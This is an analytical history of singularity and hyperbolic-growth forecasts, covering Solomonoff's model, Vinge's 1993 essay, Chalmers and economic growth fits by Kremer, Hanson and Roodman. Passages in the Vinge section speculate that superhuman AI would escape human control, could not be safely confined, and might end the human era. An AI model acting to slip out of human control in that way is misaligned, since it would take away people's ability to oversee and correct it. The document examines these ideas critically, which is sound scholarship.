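dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation states that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines for it. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, so x would double every four years if the community stayed at its human size. Together the equations give

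dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, almost exactly as in the 1960 population equation. Growth speeds up here because having more computer scientists lowers the cost of each one, whereas in the 1960 equation having more people made it easier for the population to grow.

Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, meaning that each year's budget would buy, at the starting price, computers equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Exact integration gives slightly shorter times. Cutting the budget by 99% delays the blow-up by only 17 years because human researchers keep making computers cheaper.

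To estimate a date for the "infinity point", Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his figure for the whole community, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the cost would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity point in about 2036. This schedule covers only the hardware, and the machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years to find.

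With R at 0.1, the equations give the following course:

| Size of the community, in multiples of the human one | Years after the start | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15 days |
| Infinite | 11.0 | 0 |

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. In his equations, the community reaches that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so his forecast does not require the equations to hold all the way to infinity. However, computing costs would have to be halving every 15 days by then, and Ord notes that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

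The model assumes that machines can do the research as well as people can, and that doubling the computing power doubles the rate of research. It also assumes that each doubling of x takes the same amount of research as the last, with no extra time needed for things like building factories, and that computing power has no physical limit within the range that matters.

Solomonoff considered the continued exponential fall in computing costs to be the critical part. It had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was "a faith based on performance of the past". But the blow-up comes from the assumption that more research capacity shortens every doubling, with no lower limit on how short a doubling can be. If c is removed from the second equation, costs fall steadily, with x doubling every four years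 for ever, and the community grows only exponentially.

The 2 + 1 + ½ series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before, it takes three-quarters as long instead of half, and the blow-up moves from year 4 to year 8. If each takes twice as much research, the extra work offsets the faster machines, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Solomonoff's two equations have the same threshold. Ord points out that chip-makers have needed more and more labour to keep computing power growing at its usual rate, so the assumption of constant effort is too generous, though this alone does not show that the threshold has been crossed.

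A fixed delay in each doubling also prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth can still be very fast. If each doubling of computing speed takes an extra month of construction that research cannot shorten, speed rises a thousandfold in less than five years and then doubles about once a month.

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suggested that his second assumption might be too cautious. The parts of one large machine can exchange ideas far more fully than separate people can, so doubling its size might more than double its output. He also thought he might have underestimated the cost of brain-like hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, and expected the two errors to partly cancel.

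Solomonoff reasoned that a community a hundred times as large might produce a century's worth of science in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and computers all arriving within twelve months. Vinge had expected human understanding to fail at about this point, but Solomonoff expected forecasting to improve, because the machines would have better models of society and more computing power to run them. However, a published forecast can change what people do and so make itself false. Solomonoff also wanted the machines to explain each new technology to people, and thought people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain.

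## Vinge's 1993 essay

Ten years after the *Omni* article, Vinge set out his idea at length at Vision-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. His audience was largely aerospace engineers. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium to encourage speculation about the distant future. Schilling (1992) billed Vinge as a mathematician and science-fiction writer in *Announcement and CFP*. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), also contain papers on exploring Mars by remote control, simulating rocket engines and colonising the Milky Way. A slightly changed version of Vinge's essay appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter.

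In the essay's abstract, Vinge predicts that people will have the means within thirty years to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asks whether people can avoid this and, if they can't, whether they can steer events so that they survive.

### Four routes and a range of dates

The essay opens with the claim that a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth is close. Its cause would be the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, and Vinge lists four ways in which this might happen:

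1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes are not independent, because all four would suffer if computer hardware stopped improving. Vinge says that the first three depend on better hardware. In comments he wrote in 2003, published with a reprint of the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he adds that the biological route indirectly depends on it too.

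Vinge based his forecast largely on the remarkably steady improvement in hardware over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. So Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike the date for infinite population published in 1960, these dates do not come from an equation.

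He also described signs that people should see as the singularity approached. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. They seemed to take decades to spread when he began writing, but about eighteen months by 1993, though he said he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought the singularity would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters".

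### The runaway

Vinge argues that once superhuman minds are doing the research, progress will be much faster and should include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". This is Good's feedback loop, and Vinge supports it with an analogy from evolution.

Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, so an improvement takes many generations to spread. People can imagine the result of an action without taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that computers running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He thought developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century.

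The analogy makes one more large acceleration plausible, but it does not show that further accelerations would follow, each sooner than the last. Imagination can replace an experiment only when people already understand the world well enough to predict the result. Otherwise they have to build something and test it, and faster thinking does little to shorten a clinical trial or the construction of a chip factory.

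Vinge calls the process "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and says it might happen in the blink of an eye. The essay contains no growth equation. Its thirty numbered sources include science fiction, biology and computer science but no growth economics, and Solomonoff's 1985 paper is not among them. "Exponential" is therefore best read in its everyday sense of "very fast".

Taken literally, the word "exponential" would rule out growth to infinity in a finite time. Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth. Such growth can be rather slow. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

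The phrase "on a still-shorter time scale", by contrast, describes a generation time that keeps shrinking. This can make growth reach infinity in a finite time, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

But generation times can also shrink forever without intelligence reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose they are 10 years, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on, so that generation number n takes 10/n years. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so only finitely many generations arrive by any given date. If each is 10% more intelligent than the last, the first century brings more than 12,000 generations and multiplies intelligence by more than 10⁵⁰⁰. Intelligence then grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. Vinge's wording fits both this pattern and one in which intelligence reaches infinity in a finite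 time.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) adds intelligence to Solomonoff's series by making each successor 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast. Intelligence and speed then become infinite on the same date, though Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the process before then.

### What Vinge meant by the failure of models

Vinge says he uses the word "singularity" because human models of the future would fail. He writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. By this definition, very fast economic growth under human direction would not count as a singularity, even if it followed a hyperbola, but the creation of a single superhuman mind might count even if growth were slow.

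Vinge says he has "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event. Another speaker at Vision-21, the roboticist Hans Moravec, was much less cautious. In a paper that NASA published in the same volume, he assumes that intelligent machines will compete for matter and space, and will use both ever more efficiently. He calculates that the atoms of the solar system could store 10³⁰ cities, each with a million simulated inhabitants. In a workshop on the paper, audience members questioned whether practically immortal beings would still want to compete.

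Their objection helps show the scope of Vinge's claim. A limit on how much information an atom can hold would presumably still apply after smarter minds arrive. Forecasts of what those minds would want have much less basis, and most of human history depends on what people wanted.

### The comparison with a shock wave

Vinge compares the Singularity to a shock wave in a compressible flow, because it comes nearer "as we accelerate through the critical speed". He does not explain the comparison. A compressible flow is one in which the fluid's density changes appreciably, as air's does around a fast aircraft.

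Pressure disturbances travel through air at the speed of sound. They run ahead of a slow aircraft, so the air in front starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. An aircraft flying faster than sound catches up with its own disturbances. The air ahead stays undisturbed until it meets a thin layer, the shock, where pressure and density jump. If the aircraft has a blunt nose, the shock stands far in front of it when it flies just above the speed of sound, and moves closer as it speeds up.

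Vinge compares the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow just after remarking that ideas spread in eighteen months instead of decades. He probably means that the faster society changes, the less warning people will have of the Singularity and the less time they will have to adjust.

A shock is also a different kind of singularity from a blow-up in population, because the jump is finite. In the textbook treatment of air, the density rises at most sixfold, however fast the aircraft flies. The change is infinitely steep in the simplest equations, but in real air viscosity spreads it over a very thin layer. The air continues on the far side in a new state. A shock therefore suits Vinge's event better than a curve that ends at infinity, since he expected history to continue afterwards without people at its centre. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits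 the comparison with a shock.

### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge divides superhuman intelligence into two kinds. One, "weak superhumanity", is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. In his example it runs a million times faster, so it would get more than eleven days of thought every second and about 19,000 years every week. He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

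Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a different kind of mind from a human one. He found it hard to describe, and illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human ..." He added that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to have many capable parts and to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allow. He doubted that people could safely confine superhuman minds.

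Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed weak superhumanity, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. His analogy with evolution, however, is mainly about speed, since it compares slower and faster ways of trying out solutions. His claim that human models would fail depends more on strong superhumanity, because a fast human mind would still have human motives. The argument therefore needs an extra step, in which fast minds learn how to build minds unlike their own.

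At the closing panel, whose transcript NASA published, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked why machines that learned from the world would become smarter and not just faster. Moravec replied that a faster mind is a smarter one, because it can finish larger problems in the time available. Landis answered that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years.

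Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog with a sped-up mind to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so Walsh argues that faster chips alone will not bring greater intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions two replies. An AI might have better mental representations than people do, which would make its thinking better as well as faster. Researchers might also copy a human brain into a computer, a technique called brain emulation.

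Emulation is a good answer to the dog argument. Speed lets a mind solve sooner what it could have solved eventually. A dog would not learn chess at any speed, but people can do AI research, so a large group of emulated researchers running at high speed might find a route to strong superhumanity, if human minds can find one at all.

Later writers kept the distinction under other names. Chalmers separates a "speed explosion" from an "intelligence explosion" and points out that either could happen without the other. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which quotes Vinge's abstract at the start, also treats them separately.

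### From hardware to intelligence

Vinge's dates depend on an inference from computing power to intelligence. He reports on a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a brain, but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. Some thought that the largest computers had at least a thousandth of a brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes 20 years and the larger one 66.

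Most of the participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032), which is almost the same as Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. But Vinge expected the software to be difficult, with "lots of false starts", and thought intelligent machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. His dates leave little time for that. If hardware had matched the brain in 2025, for example, the software would have had to follow within five years. The routes through networks and interfaces could avoid this delay, since they can use the brains that people already have.

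Vinge also described a future without a Singularity. If neurons had as much computing power as the pessimists thought, or if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right to doubt machine intelligence, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing better chips. People would have very powerful machines and the period would look like a golden age, but progress would end.

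In his 2003 comments, Vinge says that this passage missed the strongest argument against him, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He offers a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubled every two years, that maximum would rise by only a fixed amount every two years.

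Chalmers likewise took software to be the main bottleneck, and so considered hardware trends a poor guide to dates. But more hardware can sometimes produce better software. In deep learning, programs learn from examples through many-layered neural networks. Walsh, though a critic of the singularity, attributes the improvements it brought largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, both of which need more processing power. People still had to discover a learning method that improved with size, and Vinge could not have predicted from hardware trends whether or when they would.

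Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, also depended on growing effort rather than a law of nature. According to an economic review that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Extending the curve to 2030 therefore meant assuming that companies would keep increasing their effort, or that machines would take over the work.

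### From human level to far beyond it

Vinge gives only one sentence to the step from a machine that equals people to one that surpasses them. If people can build the first, Vinge writes, "there is little doubt" that they can build the second shortly afterwards.

At the panel, Landis asked how any intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. According to NASA's transcript, Vinge answered that "design" might be too strong a word. Programmers could use existing tools to generate partial solutions, keep the ones that worked well and repeat the process. They would not fully understand the result, just as parents don't fully understand their children. This deals with the worry that the task is impossible in principle, since natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced people, but it does not show that the process would be quick.

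Selection also requires a way to recognise improvement, and an audience member asked how people would recognise a higher intelligence. Moravec proposed practical tests, such as beating people in business or at chess. Such tests work for tasks with a clear result, but wisdom or political judgement would be much harder to select for.

Chalmers gives the argument that Vinge left out. He distinguishes three levels: human-level AI; AI+, which is more intelligent than any person; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Getting from human level to AI+ requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would qualify. Having children doesn't qualify, because parents cannot produce a genius just by getting better at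 it. Emulation doesn't qualify on its own, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Running an emulation on fast hardware would give only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, Good's feedback loop may die out. Chalmers defends it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing of importance. This is a single example, and the machine was far less intelligent than Turing.

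Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, but in 2016 people still had to devise every improvement to the learning algorithms. That describes the technology of 2016 and doesn't show that machines could never do such work. Diminishing returns are a more lasting difficulty. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as expecting the easy improvements to come first and later ones to be rarer and smaller.

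The phrase "far beyond human" is also a problem because intelligence has no natural unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that his argument works only for measures that fit people's intuitions reasonably well. He also gives a version that does not rely on general intelligence, in which some ability, such as programming, increases the ability to create systems that are even better at it. Other abilities then rise only if they are linked to that one. Vinge's conclusion needs many such links, because a machine that excelled only at designing machines would not by itself put human affairs beyond human understanding.

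### Why competition would make it unavoidable

Vinge was sure that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

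This argument is persuasive for small steps. A slightly better chip or program seldom looks dangerous enough for anyone to give up its benefits, and many such steps could bring everyone close to building a superhuman mind. The argument is weaker for the final step, because a government that really believed such a mind would destroy its makers would see no advantage in building it first. Whether a ban could hold would then depend largely on how well governments could check on each other, which Vinge does not discuss.

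Chalmers thinks that a lack of will is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might decide against it, or superhuman machines might see no benefit in creating their own successors. Vinge's argument does not cover the machines' decision. On the human decision, cadets and staff at the West Point military academy reasoned as Vinge had, though they would not be the ones deciding. When Chalmers raised the matter with them, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

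At Vision-21, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker asked the panel whether people wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. According to NASA's transcript, the virtual reality pioneer Myron Krueger replied that there was a competition "to get to this place you don't want to go".

Vinge still thought that people had some influence over the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche that people would set off, and thought that small differences at the start might make it less harmful. He admitted that people might not know which differences would help.

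### Intelligence amplification

Vinge hoped to find that push in intelligence amplification, the idea behind his story about the chimpanzee. People would extend their own abilities through computers, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate AI. He thought this was already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever someone made information easier to find or share. He estimated that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

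He also expected it to be much easier than AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so engineers could build on it without first working out how it produces a mind. His suggestions included:

- programs that combine human intuition with a computer's ability to search
- chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers
- access to computers and networks away from a desk
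- software that makes a group more effective than its members
- the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought might lead to the Singularity before anything else did

Some of the proposals went further and linked computers directly to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would grow around the connection. Vinge notes in his comments that by 2003 the chess champion Garry Kasparov had developed the idea of matches between computer-assisted players. When Vinge reread Good's 1965 paper, he found that Good had also proposed teams of humans and computers.

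Vinge had hoped that this approach would be clearly safer, because people would take part in the change themselves. He ended up unsure, and said only that the proposals might give people more options. One reviewer pointed out to him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". People also carry instincts from millions of years in which losing a competition could be deadly, and amplification would give those instincts more power. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from "fang and talon". He added that even an Internet that woke up together with all of humanity could be a nightmare.

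Another argument for amplification, which Vinge did not make, is that it would give people more time to notice mistakes. Chalmers expects biological brains to limit the speed of any system that relies on them. If every round of improvement includes some work at human speed, the generation time cannot fall below a certain minimum, and by Ord's result growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. But this limit would last only until someone replaced the slow human part, and whoever did so first would gain an advantage in the competition Vinge describes. For similar reasons, Chalmers expects enhanced brains to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

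### The worst and best outcomes

If people could neither prevent nor control the singularity, Vinge thought, the result could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out, though he thought this might not be the most frightening possibility. A superhuman civilisation might still use minds of human ability, for instance as components of larger minds, and these might be the closest things to people that remained. Some might only process signals, while others might seem very human, but with a devotion to one task that would put them in a mental hospital today.

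Vinge found some hope in a rule he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The stronger side has no obvious reason to follow this rule, but Vinge thought that if people managed to live by it, that would be some evidence that such kindness was plausible elsewhere.

In the best case, human beings would become their own successors. Anyone who preferred to stay unchanged would be treated well, and might even seem to be in charge of godlike servants. People could live as long as the universe allowed. But a mind would have to grow to avoid resembling "a repeating tape loop" more than a person after a few thousand years, and it might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. In a paper in NASA's proceedings, Moravec similarly argues on economic grounds that a human mind living in a computer would replace its slow parts one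 by one to keep up with AI systems, until nobody could call it human.

Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought this fulfilled old dreams of people truly knowing one another, but was also a lot like his worst case. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. He still expected some kind of ethics to survive, which might, for example, distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them.

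This is a reasonable point about merged minds, because promises, punishment and property all depend on knowing who is who and would need new rules if people could divide and combine. It does not apply to human extinction, which would happen to ordinary, separate people. Chalmers leaves many questions about such a future open, but he calls an end to disease good and the destruction of all sentient life bad. Vinge also uses the old frame when he sorts the possible outcomes into those to fear and "the best we can ask for".

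## Long-run economic growth and models that blow up, 1993 to 2020

Vinge's essay drew nothing from growth economics. In August 1993, a few months after his talk at Vision-21, the economist Michael Kremer published *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which presents a model in which human inventiveness alone can drive growth to infinity in a finite time. Kremer (1993) explained in economic terms the pattern behind the 1960 population equation, in which the growth rate rises with the number of people.

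### More people, more ideas

In this model food limits the population, and the population produces the ideas that raise the limit. People work a fixed amount of land, and their total output is

Y = A·N^α

where A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and α is below 1. Each extra worker therefore adds less than the last, and output per person, A/N^(1−α), falls as the land fills up. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus, who argued that numbers rise when people have more than they need to live on and fall when they have less. If this adjustment is fast, output per person always returns to a subsistence level m, and the population is as large as technology allows:

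N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

Ideas differ from land in that any number of people can use them at once, a property that economists call nonrivalry. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

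(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g measures a person's inventiveness. Since N grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A, it follows that

dN/dt = (g/(1−α))·N²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, and it blows up.

The result still holds if ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones had proposed writing the research equation as dA/dt = gNA^φ, where φ = 1 gives the version above. With φ = 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The exponent on N then drops from 2 to 5/3, which is still above 1.

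Technology might also accelerate its own growth, regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that this effect would need a φ of about 4 to match the population record. With that value, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made its growth rate eight times as high, but nothing like that happened.

The model does not imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it used technology invented all over the world. A fair test must therefore look at either the world as a whole or societies that had no contact with one another, and Kremer tried both.

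### A million years of population estimates

Kremer assembled 38 estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which give growth rates for 37 periods. The first three estimates come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the later ones from the United Nations. He compared each period's growth rate with the population at its start.

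In Kremer's data, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% if long periods are weighted more heavily than short ones. If technology had advanced independently of population, the growth rate would have been unrelated to population size. When Kremer estimated the power of N in the growth rate instead of assuming it, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 1 in the simple model.

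The fit is less impressive than it sounds. World population was below a billion at the start of 27 of the 37 periods, so those points cluster in one corner of the graph, and the ten periods since 1850 largely determine the slope. A single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution would have produced much the same line.

Kremer answers this worry by averaging growth over long spans. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, so growth sped up well before there were factories. But this comparison relies on the oldest and least reliable figures.

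The fitted line, continued from the 1990 population, reaches infinity in late 2025, about a year before the date published in 1960. Kremer did not expect this to happen, because a fuller version of his model includes falling birth rates.

### Regions cut off by the sea

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another for thousands of years. Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. If all five began with the same technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest.

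By 1500, the level of technology in each region followed the order of land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and calendars. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If every ordering of these five regions were equally likely, this one would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring.

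Kremer also worked out what population densities the equation predicts, choosing its one free constant to match the Old World:

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. The constant is also more than six times the one estimated from world population data, and would have made the Old World's population infinite in the 1570s. Kremer suggests several adjustments, including a larger starting population, which raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The ranking of the regions is better evidence than their densities, though it is only a single ranking of five places. A larger landmass also has more kinds of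 plants and animals to domesticate, which would favour the same regions even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### History as a few growth regimes

Once people began to turn extra output into higher incomes instead of more children, population became a poor measure of what humanity could produce. The economist Robin Hanson therefore used total world output, as estimated by the economic historian DeLong (1998). His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of output as a few growth regimes, each with a constant doubling time. His preferred formula combines three exponentials and allows each transition to be sharp or gradual.

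| Growth regime | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The shift to farming appears abrupt, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The shift to industry appears gradual. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

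Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for this curve, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the exponentials have eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has at most three, so the exponentials should fit better even if growth really was hyperbolic.

If growth sped up again by about as much as in one of the earlier changeovers, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of Hanson's later version has days instead of weeks. The range is narrow but comes from only three earlier speed-ups, one of which compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human output.

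Growth has since fallen short of the preferred version's prediction. Halfway through a changeover, its formula gives a growth rate midway between the old and new ones, so world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. DeLong's figures include an allowance for better and more varied goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points. Hanson's simpler sum of four exponentials, whose industrial term doubles every 15 years, comes closer.

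If growth regimes like Hanson's followed one another forever, output would still reach infinity in a finite time. Each regime lasts for perhaps eight or nine doublings and grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the economy doubled every two weeks in one regime, it would double roughly every two hours in the next, and the whole infinite series would fit within months. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series, though not to ask about one more regime.

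### A date around 2052

Johansen and Sornette tried to show that a single accelerating curve fits population, output and share prices. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, DeLong's output series and six stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790.

A plain hyperbola fit the population figures with several preset blow-up dates, so it did not determine the date. A fit with the date left free gave 2078. The two physicists then added oscillations that shorten as the blow-up approaches, each lasting about a third as long as the one before. Such oscillations occur near some physical breakdowns, such as the rupture of materials. Adding them moved the date to 2056, though a second solution gave 2079.

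To test this result, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on eight versions of the series, adding or dropping a few points at either end. Seven of the fits gave their estimate of 2052, plus or minus ten years. The eighth, on data ending in 1970, gave a different result. With seven adjustable numbers and so few data points, a close fit is weak evidence for the oscillations, and the ten-year margin reflects only the effect of adding or dropping points.

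The date of 2053 from the Dow Jones index is weaker confirmation than it looks, because many different curves fit the index about equally well. The authors kept only the five whose oscillations resembled those they had found before stock market crashes. The best of these put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018 to 2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, first closed above 40,000 in May 2024 and has not come near 100,000.

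World output adds less support than the abstract suggests. Johansen and Sornette tried only three preset dates for it, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three worked. They also fitted the logarithm of output instead of output itself, so their curve rises faster than an ordinary hyperbola.

They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 but argued that this did not count against their theory. They reasoned that friction and finite size round off every real singularity, and that 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. But most of a hyperbola's growth takes place in that last 4%. If slowing growth is also a sign of the approaching transition, it is hard to say what population figures would have counted against the theory.

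### Adding chance to the curve

History has accidents, and a smooth curve treats them as errors of measurement. In a model with feedback their effects last: a plague that delays the wheel by a thousand years delays everything that depends on it. David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built such shocks into the growth equation. In words, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has

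growth rate of output = s·y^B + δ + a random shock at every moment

where y is world output, s measures how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ covers wear and loss. B corresponds to r − 1 in the general growth equation, so any B above zero allows a blow-up, and Kremer's simple model has a B of 1.

For any starting level of output, the equation gives a probability for every later level, including infinity. Roodman looked for the parameters that make the recorded history most likely. His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. They give a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median blow-up date of 2047 (standard error eight years).

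If the fitted equation is right, the chance that growth starting from 2019 output never blows up is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. When the same model is fitted to data starting in one million BC, early humanity has a 97.8% chance of never taking off, but when the data start in 10,000 BC, takeoff is practically certain from the start. Roodman says the model is surely incomplete, and the large difference between these two results supports that view.

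The dates also depend on which data go in:

| Estimate | Data | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, hyperbola for comparison | Output, 2 million BC to about 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, DeLong's figures | Output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2022 |
| Kremer, line continued from 1990 | Population, 1 million BC to 1990 | 2025 |
| Roodman, his own figures cut off early | Output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred | Output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
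| Johansen and Sornette | Population, 0 to 1998 | 2052 |
| Roodman, longest series, yearly after 1950 | Output, 1 million BC to 2019 | 2060 |
| Roodman, population only | Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

The two estimates from Roodman's own output figures since 10,000 BC are the most informative. Adding 19 years of data made the median predicted date of infinite output 16 years later, moving it from 2031 to 2047.

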